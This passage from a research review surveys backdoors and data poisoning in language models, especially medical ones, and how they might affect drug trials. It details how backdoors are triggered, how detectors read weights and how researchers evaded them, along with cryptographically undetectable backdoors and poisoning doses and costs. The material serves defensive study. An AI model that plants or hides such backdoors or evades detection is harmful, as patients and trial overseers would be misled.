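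Backdoors triggered by meaning could also be set off by related subjects. The researchers trained one on various phrases for a single American politician, and it also responded to the names of two others, up to 97% of the time. If a medical backdoor did the same, a tester might find it by trying a related side effect. The hardest case in the collection was a model that turned hostile about one named person, because the trigger was the subject of the conversation rather than a special inserted word. Hughes and colleagues think token searches would miss this attack, as would anyone who doesn't already suspect that person is the target.

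The backdoors had little effect on standard benchmarks. Average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points, falling for some planted behaviours and rising for others. The researchers suggest watching for such shifts, but a user can see one only by comparing the model with a clean version, which the researchers' own scenario assumes the user doesn't have.

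### Reading the weights without running the model

The methods described so far all run the suspect model, but others look for traces of a backdoor in the weights alone. Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction were the two main approaches to come out of TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that weight analysis could work, but that detectors gave varied results on models new to them. The detectors worked on new model designs but were extremely sensitive to details such as the type of trigger and the learning rate used in training (how far each step moves the weights).

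LoRA adapters seem easier to scan because they contain only what the fine-tuning changed. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. The classifier made no errors on new adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Lelle also separated the two groups perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using little more than the size of the changes.

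A detector that scores perfectly in the laboratory may do worse outside it. The researchers trained the classifier on adapters they had poisoned themselves, and an attacker may use another method. Detection can also become less accurate as models get larger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

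These classifiers only label an adapter as clean or backdoored. Khilar's own method names part of the trigger, and requires neither examples of backdoored models nor any idea of what the backdoor does. It starts from the reasoning that a model can respond to a particular word only if fine-tuning changed the weights that process that word. For a table of weights W, the change is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference),

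where the reference is a clean fine-tuned version of the same base model. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the activations x(k) that the token produces at a given layer of the trusted base model, and calculates how strongly the change acts on them:

s(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖, averaged over the tables that receive the layer's input.

This score is nearly useless by itself, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value:

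z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

Here μ(k) is the token's average score among clean fine-tuned models, and d(k) is the standard deviation of those scores. About five such models are enough, and they need not have been trained on the same task. The method repeats this at several early layers, takes each token's highest value, and returns the one word or fragment with the highest value overall.

Khilar tested this on small models that answered questions about capital cities. When a two-word trigger phrase came first, the backdoored models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. After fixing the procedure, Khilar applied it to 14 backdoored models of two designs. In all 14, the top-ranked token, from a vocabulary of around 50,000, was part of the trigger.

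Khilar then tried to evade the method. Leaving the earliest layers untrained, so that they contained no trace of the trigger, reduced recovery only to 12 of 14, because the method also scans slightly deeper layers. But the method failed on all 16 models when Khilar placed the backdoor deeper still and filled all the scanned layers with plausible changes. Random noise was enough for this, and the backdoors still worked as well as before.

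In the most serious attack, Khilar trained models to evade the test by adding a penalty that kept the trigger's score low. Across two triggers and four penalty strengths, the test failed to recover the trigger in any of the eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean questions did not change. An attacker needs only the base model and the published formula.

In each of these eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the method reads, and was lost only when the method combined the results into a single answer. Reporting the top token from each place would therefore have caught all eight. Khilar doesn't offer this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would raise on clean models.

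The models had at most about half a billion parameters, and poisoned examples made up an eighth of the training data. The method also discards numbers and very short words. An unusual two-word phrase is probably one of the easiest triggers to find this way. A common medical term, or a side effect that doctors describe in many ways, would produce a weaker signal.

### A harmless trigger in Gaperon-8B

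Researchers rarely get to study a backdoor that was in a model from the start of its training. Gaperon-8B, an open-weight French and English model with 8 billion parameters, is an exception. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how the trigger works inside the model.

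The trigger succeeded 98.9% of the time. Reordering its three words made little difference unless the researchers reversed them completely, which cut the rate to about 70%. Shuffling the fragments that make up the words mostly eliminated the effect. This is further evidence that backdoors respond to some inexact versions of their triggers but not others.

The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence. Kulumba and colleagues found that a few early layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last position in the text. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and most of its conversion into French happens in the final layer.

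To see what the signal looked like as it passed through the model, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. When the trigger was present, the probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and recognised French again only at the very end. But damaging the activations at that last position, at any layer, stopped the switch, which shows that the signal was present throughout.

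A defence that looked for signs of French in the model's middle layers would therefore have missed the backdoor. If a medical backdoor worked the same way, a probe for heart failure might give the right diagnosis in most layers while the model's final answer was wrong. In principle that mismatch could expose the backdoor, but it would appear only on notes that contain the trigger.

The study tested one trigger in one model, and switching languages is a simpler task than changing a diagnosis. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. They acknowledge that this representation is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden, so they rely mainly on the experiments in which they damaged the activations. Damaging the activations also tended to spoil the model's text, so it would not work as a repair.

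### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better scanners might close some of these gaps, but some backdoors are impossible for any practical scanner to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

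In this work, "undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems underlying modern cryptography have no efficient solution. A tester with unlimited computing time could find these backdoors by exhaustive search.

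In the weaker, black-box version of the result, the tester can run the model but cannot look inside. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, and reverses the model's answer if they do. Without the secret key, the tester can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, however many they try. This works for any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can survive further training.

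In the stronger, white-box version, the tester has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor this way in two types of network. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that a hidden cluster in a large random graph is hard to find.

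Both types have only one hidden layer, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, whereas language models have dozens. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the white-box result to language models, but it relies on scrambling programs with a method that is far too slow for practical use. Even the models without a backdoor in that work have to contain scrambled programs.

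Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. In these networks, the first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n input values into m, and the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much. An attacker who chooses the first layer dishonestly gets a secret pattern they can add to any input while barely changing the output. The honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that no test, even with unlimited computing power, could beat guessing by more than roughly √(m/n). Ordinary language models are designed differently, and this backdoor makes distinct inputs produce nearly the same output, which is not the same as making a model give a chosen wrong answer.

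These theorems help the attacker in the heart trial less than they might seem to. An undetectable backdoor has to respond to inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data, or testers would find them, so someone must alter each input with the secret key. The side effect appears in the notes without anyone altering them, so a doctor who rereads a fair number of notes from the new trial will see the errors. An attacker who wants to change the result of a trial has to affect many patients, which is hard to hide from people who check those patients' records.

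Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't plant this cryptographic kind of backdoor with poisoned examples if the examples' labels are the only means of teaching the model the trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate detector. So if the rule for the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn from examples, the model can't learn it from examples either.

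Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' detectors with 85% to 93%. When the trigger followed a rule based on a cryptographic problem, both the models and the detectors stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

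The defender in this proof already has thousands of examples with and without the trigger. The firm in the heart trial has none that it can identify, and getting them is the main difficulty. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing tool for reconstructing triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but mostly failed when ten separate strings had to appear together. The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

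### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and some of the same collaborators have asked whether a user could clean a model without first checking it for a backdoor. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. This works only if the defender knows how large those changes can be, and an attacker who expects the noise can prepare for it.

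Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a method with firmer guarantees, which they explain with a faulty adding machine. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at some limit, as the hours on a clock do, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs scattered at random. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u and ask for three results instead of one:

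x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

Each question now involves a random number, so the program will probably answer all three correctly, even if x + y is one of the sums it gets wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without revealing to the user which sums were faulty.

The researchers proved that similar methods remove backdoors from models when the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical forms, including straight-line relationships, polynomials and shallow decision trees. These methods need no access to the weights and make assumptions only about the task, not about the suspect model. Because of those assumptions, they don't yet help with discharge notes. Nobody knows how to replace the question of whether one patient had heart failure with random questions about other notes and then combine the answers. The researchers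 call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

The table sets out what each method needs.

| Method | Weights | Training data | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | No | No | No | No | Test inputs that contain the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Only to confirm a candidate | Poisoned text that the model memorised |
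| Gradient search (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Never recovered a trigger |
| Ranking of candidate tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | Only to filter out jailbreaks | No | No | Yes | A list that includes the trigger |
| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | Adapters already labelled clean or poisoned |
| Trigger recovery from weights (Khilar) | Yes | No | Base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | No | An attacker who has not trained against the test |
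| Learning the trigger from examples (Kaneko) | Yes | No | Base model | Only to label examples | Many inputs with and without the trigger |
| Removal without detection (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | No | Correctly labelled samples, in some versions | No | No | A task with a suitable mathematical form |

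## What poisoned medical models did in experiments

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed false medical articles into pretraining data and measured how often the resulting models wrote something that could harm a patient. The false articles made up as little as 0.001% of the training text, and the attack used no trigger.

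### False articles in the training text

The researchers used The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. Most of its medical content comes from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of research papers, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles about general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. It produced 150,000 of them in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. One was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A set of 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

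The researchers trained much smaller models of their own, according to the paper's supplement, although NYU Langone, their hospital, describes the experiment as an attack on popular models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some of the researchers' models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31 billion tokens, and others had 4 billion parameters and were trained on 105 billion tokens. The researchers fed the false articles into training at a chosen rate and put nothing online, in effect assuming that the poison had already got past the developer's filters.

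To test a model, researchers gave it a few opening words about some aspect of a medical subject, such as its risks or treatment, and let it continue. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each passage was harmful.

False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for the first six poisoned models. These models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the articles had not covered, according to Ars Technica's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. This makes the attack less precise than a backdoor and gives a tester more chances to notice it.

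The researchers then tried smaller doses, with vaccines as the only subject. More than 10% of answers were harmful at a dose of 0.01%, and more than 7% at 0.001%, the smallest dose at which they found a statistically significant effect. For the larger model, 0.001% was about a million tokens, or 2,000 articles. Futurism quotes the paper as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content at this dose. That figure is lower because it counts only the rise over a clean model, which can also write harmful text.

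Alber and colleagues estimate that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must supply a fixed percentage of the training data. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, as Souly and colleagues found for a simpler behaviour, 2,000 articles might be enough. Alber and colleagues trained only two sizes of model, which is too few to determine which assumption is correct.

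The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, including several sets of medical questions. This is limited evidence that such benchmarks cannot detect poisoning, because models this small generally do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall. The exams also cover all of medicine, while the low-dose attack concerned only vaccines.

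Three common remedies made no significant difference. The researchers told a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. But these models had not been post-trained, so they had never learned to follow instructions or use supplied documents well. The researchers acknowledge that the results might differ for a post-trained model.

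### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues had more success checking what a model wrote. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relation, such as "insulin – may treat – diabetes". Theirs contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 facts, which software had extracted from PubMed papers.

The check begins with GPT-4 breaking a passage into statements of the same form. A smaller model then finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". Finally, the program looks for the whole statement in the graph and flags it if it is missing. Negative statements need an extra rule because the graph contains almost none. To check that aspirin does not treat a stroke caused by bleeding, the program looks up the claim that it does and, because that claim is missing, does not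 flag the negative statement.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure is high partly because harmful passages were common in the test. Together with the check's overall accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful. Of every 1,000 passages, the check would have flagged 656 of the 714 harmful ones and 161 of the 286 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 56%. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, as in the low-dose experiment, about nine out of ten flagged answers would be harmless.

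A graph of this kind also misses some errors. The relations the researchers list cover treatments, causes, side effects and diagnoses, but not doses, so a tenfold overdose of the right drug could pass the check. The graph may also have no entry for a new drug, in which case the check would flag true statements about it. The check would not help in the heart trial, because no general database records whether a particular patient had heart failure.

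False papers can also make a medical knowledge graph unreliable. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built a graph from 3,818,528 papers and used it to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. Scientists use such rankings to look for promising treatments. The researchers then wrote a program, Scorpius, that generates a false abstract to promote a chosen drug. Adding one false abstract per drug–disease pair moved 71.3% of the pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

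New and rarely studied drugs were easier to promote than familiar ones. Larger and more varied graphs were harder to manipulate, and a graph built from peer-reviewed papers was also harder to manipulate than one of the same size built from preprints. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack considerably. GPT-4 was poor at spotting the false abstracts, and 78.2% of them passed even its strict setting.

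A company that relied on a corrupted ranking might choose the wrong drug for its next trial, but an uncorrupted trial would still show whether the drug worked. The damage is also easier to repair than in a language model, because the graph's owner can delete the false paper and rebuild the graph.

### False facts in a finished model

An attacker can edit a finished model without getting anything into its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer, could replace a true medical association with a false one. For example, the edit could make a model treat insulin as a remedy for low blood sugar, although insulin lowers blood sugar.

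They tested 1,025 such facts on four open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, one of them a specialised medical model. On average, the edit made the correct ending of a sentence less likely and the false ending much more likely. The effect held when the researchers reworded the sentence, and the false claim also appeared in the models' longer answers on related questions. GPT-4o wrote the test material, and a doctor who checked 50 of the entries found 47 fully consistent with the intended false claim.

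Han and colleagues also wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama 3. The altered model gave a different answer from the original on 36% of the questions. Some of the original answers may have been wrong and some of the new ones right, so this figure doesn't measure harm.

The edits left the models' perplexity on ordinary text unchanged, since one altered fact hardly affects an average over a lot of text. A tester would have to ask about the affected drug to find the error.

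### Fine-tuning on poisoned patient notes

Reading discharge notes for a trial requires a model to judge individual patients, not just recall facts about insulin. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) came closer to this task in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, then used 1,000 for fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

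For each note, the models had to recommend for or against a Covid-19 vaccine and list the drugs to prescribe and the tests to order. The poisoned training answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed a dangerous combination of ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, and ordered unnecessary scans. They also gave plausible medical reasons. The table shows how often four of the models made each recommendation after fine-tuning on clean answers and after fine-tuning on poisoned ones.

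| Model | Vaccine: clean → poisoned | Dangerous drug combination: clean → poisoned | MRI scan: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 86.6% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 80.6% | 18.9% → 83.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

Some of the poisoned models' advice was dangerous, such as recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. But the percentages are only the share of patients for whom a model recommended the vaccine or the scan, and no doctor decided which patients should have had them. Even without an attack or any fine-tuning, the models disagreed widely. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters recommended it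 for only 8%.

The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. The effect grew with the share of poisoned answers, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75% of the training set. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because their attack used a trigger and the clean examples did not contradict it. In this attack, every clean answer about a vaccine contradicted the poisoned ones.

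Because there was no trigger, anyone who tried a poisoned model on a few notes would have seen that something was wrong. But a general medical exam would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o scored 81.9% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after clean fine-tuning for the vaccine task and 78.9% after poisoned fine-tuning. This is better evidence that such exams miss poisoning than the unchanged scores of Alber and colleagues' small models, because GPT-4o's score was high enough to fall much further.

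A few of the gaps between the poisoned and clean models' scores are hard to explain by chance, although Yang, Jin and colleagues describe the scores as similar. On MedMCQA, another set of exam questions, the poisoned vaccine model scored 3.7 points lower than the clean one, with a standard error of about one point.

Poisoned fine-tuning changed Llama 3.3's weights more than clean fine-tuning did, but a user would need a clean model for comparison to notice this or the gaps in exam scores. Rewording the input cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, but by only about 10 points when the attacker had also trained on reworded inputs. GPT-4 could barely distinguish malicious answers from clean ones, probably because the malicious answers came with convincing reasons.

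### Backdoors in clinical records and images

The model in the heart trial classifies notes correctly until a particular topic comes up. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on models that classify clinical notes, also from MIMIC-III. During training, the researchers manipulated the models' attention so that they relied heavily on the trigger. They reasoned that a model can learn a trigger quickly because it is much simpler than the language of clinical notes. The attacker must control the training, as the person who uploaded the heart trial's model did.

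*SCOUT* (2025) reports success rates for backdoors in small medical models, before and after several defences. Three text classifiers for a diagnosis task were 90% to 92% accurate on clean inputs, and the attack worked on 95% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger. *SCOUT*'s own defence reduced the attack's success rate to between 25% and 44%. In seven medical chatbots, the attack worked 31% to 100% of the time before any defence. After the defence, it still worked 52% of the time on the largest chatbot, which had only about a billion parameters.

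These backdoors could spread because clinical researchers share models. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), a case study on breast cancer, notes that training a clinical model takes so much computing power that researchers tend to reuse each other's. They use these models for tasks such as extracting information from health records, which is what the firm in the heart trial does.

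Some medical imaging models consult a database of old radiology reports while they write a new one. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), researchers planted subtly falsified reports in the database, and the quality of the new reports fell. One falsified report described a normal chest X-ray as showing a mildly enlarged heart and slightly prominent blood vessels in the lungs, both of which can be signs of heart failure. Like prompt injection, this attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, and cleaning the database would stop it.

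### The figure of 100 to 500 samples

In a 2026 journal article, Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of dataset size, with success rates typically 60% or more. They drew these numbers from a review of 41 earlier studies and ran no attacks themselves.

Their table of evidence gives a range of 100 to 500 images for models that read X-rays and tissue samples, but its main reference for that range, the journal version of *BadNets*, experimented with road signs and handwritten digits. The main evidence on language models comes from general text datasets and mixes pretraining with fine-tuning, although Souly and colleagues needed fewer poisoned samples for fine-tuning. In the attack on patient notes that used no trigger, even poisoning 500 of 1,000 answers did not produce the full effect for some of the scans.

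Abtahi and colleagues attribute the small number of poisoned samples needed to repetition during training. If a developer trains on the data three to five times, the model sees 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times. Repetition may be part of the reason in fine-tuning, but it is a less convincing explanation for pretraining, where a model usually sees most of the text only once.

The researchers rate their confidence as medium in five of the article's eight hypothetical scenarios and low in the other three. They rate none as high because that requires direct support from experiments relevant to health care.

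In one of the low-confidence scenarios, an insider changes 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 historical transplant records so that a model learns to favour certain hospitals when allocating organs. The researchers think this could go unnoticed for three to five years, because transplants are relatively rare and their results take years to appear. In a medium-confidence scenario, someone poisons a medical model at the company that sells it, and the backdoor reaches 50 to 200 institutions. Both scenarios are reasonable guides to where to look for attacks, but neither shows how likely such an attack is or how often it would work.

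As a defence, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several unrelated models on the same cases and having people investigate any pattern in the differences between their outputs, such as one model differing from the others mainly on patients from one group. Nobody has tested their version in a hospital, and they don't know how many false alarms it would raise.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Alber and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters and no post-training. Han and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest models in the patient-note study date from 2024.

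There is little sign that newer or larger models resist poisoning better. In the patient-note study, GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned a hidden harmful behaviour much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. Hu and colleagues found that planted facts can survive post-training, which makes it more plausible that Alber and colleagues' result would hold for a finished assistant. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the model, the wording of the questions and how each study defined harm.

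An October 2026 experiment tested false training text on more recent models, although not on medical tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and the 48-billion-parameter Kimi-Linear, on false statements about capital cities, with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained matching models on true statements for comparison. When asked directly about a capital, the poisoned models preferred the false answer 96% to 100% of the time.

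They then tested whether the false facts affected decisions. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The program chose the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the matching truthful model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. If medical models behave the same way, experiments like Han and colleagues', which count wrong answers to direct questions, may overstate the effect on decisions that draw on several answers.

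The opposite mistake is possible too. At a lower dose of 500 statements, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet some decisions about those same countries switched to the planted city. Poisoning also caused errors that the attacker did not choose. The program's accuracy with Gemma-2-9B fell from 88% to 62%, and most of the additional wrong answers were cities other than the planted one.

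Tian and Rizoiu also confirmed on a 2026 model that a broad benchmark can miss planted falsehoods. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.3 points lower on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, after training on false statements about capitals than after training on true ones. In a second pair of models, trained on statements about the spleen, the gap was 0.2 points. Training on either true or false statements lowered the score several points below the original model's, so a user who noticed the drop could not have told from it whether the training text was false.

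In a final experiment, the researchers used real Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected posts. The claim often appeared without the false number. A model trained on a fake drug trial might likewise repeat the trial's conclusion without its figures, so a search of its answers for the false figures would find nothing.

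## Where AI models handle drug trial data

Drug companies use AI at many stages of a trial, but there is little public information about which models they use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts the applications it receives that involve AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists uses that companies have discussed with European regulators. Neither source shows how often a model's output affects a trial's result.

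### How many applications involve AI

The FDA's drug centre received its first application with an AI component in 2016. It received three in 2018 and 170 in 2022, according to *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023). The FDA's policy page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives a total of more than 500 for 2016 to 2023.

In October 2025 an FDA official put the total since 2016 at more than 1,000, and counted 248 applications to test new drugs in people in 2024 alone (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA officials*). Less than two months later Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the FDA, put it at more than 800 (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). They may have used different definitions or cut-off dates, but both figures imply rapid growth. Most of the applications concern cancer drugs.

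These totals are a poor guide to how many trials a poisoned model could affect. They include AI used in manufacturing and in monitoring drugs after approval, and they do not separate small statistical models from large language models. They can also miss AI used in trial operations, which Fakhouri described as a grey area because such AI may not appear in the application even though FDA inspectors can examine it. For example, the FDA's count might not include a model that a contract research organisation used only to tidy the data.

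### From choosing patients to the regulator's review

The EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) has the more useful list, although it is not presented as complete, and companies may not have gone ahead with the uses they discussed with regulators. One entry, which closely resembles the heart trial, is the EMA's 2024 advice on a machine-learning model that automatically adjudicates clinical events, such as deaths from heart disease. Adjudicating means deciding whether an event meets the protocol's definition, which a committee of doctors normally does. Companies also told regulators that year that they were exploring generative AI for this task.

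The table lists the steps of a trial in order. The evidence that AI is used comes mainly from the EMA's list. The human checks are the usual ones in trials, and the last column is a judgement based on what each step produces.

| Step | What the model reads and writes | Usual human check | Evidence of use | Could an error reach the endpoint or safety record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites and patients | Reads health records, scans or past enrolment figures; suggests sites and patients | Investigators confirm that each patient qualifies | Companies reported using it in 2025 | Only indirectly, by changing who takes part |
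| Reading scans and biopsies | Reads images; writes scores or measurements | A specialist reviews the scores | Many tools under discussion; both agencies have qualified AIM-NASH | Yes, the endpoint |
| Extracting and judging outcomes | Reads notes and test results; records whether an event happened | A committee of doctors | EMA advice in 2024; companies exploring generative AI | Yes, both |
| Coding adverse events | Reads a description of a side effect; picks a standard term | Trained coders and doctors | Listed only for reports after approval | Yes, the safety record |
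| Cleaning data | Reads the database; flags errors or fills gaps | Data managers | Cleaning listed only for data from ordinary care; one 2025 tool estimates missing blood values | Yes, both |
| Writing statistical programs | Reads the analysis plan; writes code | Statisticians and other programmers | Not on the EMA's list | Yes, both |
| Drafting the study report | Reads results; writes text | Medical writers and statisticians | Companies use or are exploring it for regulatory documents | Not the data, but it could misdescribe them |
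| Regulator's review | Reads the application; writes summaries and answers | The regulator's own reviewers | Widespread at the FDA | Not the data, but it could affect what a reviewer notices |

The risk depends largely on whether the model's input includes data from after randomisation. Two tools on the EMA's list, MesoNet and HCCnet, predict from tissue slides how a patient's disease will develop. Statisticians can use these predictions to compare the trial arms more precisely. Slides taken before treatment don't show which patients will get the drug, so errors in predictions based on them should affect both arms about equally. Discharge notes from the trial can describe side effects that reveal the treatment, so a model that reads them could make different errors in each arm.

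Several companies have discussed using AI to build a comparison group from past patients or simulations. Randomisation also offers no protection in this case, because an error could affect the comparison group alone.

Investigators describe adverse events in their own words, so a coder matches each description to a term in MedDRA, the standard dictionary for drug safety. If a model doing this coding spread one reaction across several terms, the reaction would look rare under each one and a reviewer might miss the pattern. The sponsor has to combine the safety data from all its trials of a drug and look for such patterns, as a former FDA policy head points out in Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026).

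Statistical programming is not on the EMA's list, but companies may still use AI for it and see little reason to consult a regulator about a programming tool. A poisoned coding agent would be especially dangerous in this work.

Most of the drug industry's own examples are further from the trial endpoint. *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), from the European industry's trade association, EFPIA, describes using AI to analyse old pathology slides, generate synthetic patient data, audit research quality and screen published papers for side effects. In the pathology example, pathologists reviewed the model's work and the results did not affect anyone's care. EFPIA's minimum controls include documenting where data came from, having models independently validated and tracking versions.

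### AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool

The EMA qualified AIM-NASH for use in drug trials in March 2025, and the FDA did so in December. It was the first AI tool that either agency had qualified for this use. Qualification means that the agency accepts the tool's results as valid evidence for a stated purpose, so each company that uses it does not have to show again that it works. PathAI, the Boston company that makes the tool, now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist (PathAI, 2025).

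The tool is for trials of drugs for MASH, formerly called NASH, a disease in which fat buildup in the liver causes inflammation and scarring. These trials often compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. A pathologist scores fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring, or fibrosis, from 0 to 4. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports that two pathologists gave the same biopsy the same inflammation score only 45% of the time, and the same fibrosis stage 62% of the time.

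AIM-NASH works on scanned slides. One set of models labels each pixel as fat, scar tissue or another feature, and a second set turns the pattern of labels into scores. PathAI trained the scoring models on the judgements of ten pathologists, each of whom might tend to score high or low. Roughly, the models treated pathologist p's score for slide x as

score = f(x) + b(p),

where f(x) is the underlying score and b(p) is that pathologist's bias. The finished tool reports only f(x).

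For the main validation, PathAI used 1,501 cases from trials of three drugs. Pairs of expert pathologists set a reference score for each case, with a third to settle disagreements. PathAI then compared other readings with the reference using weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

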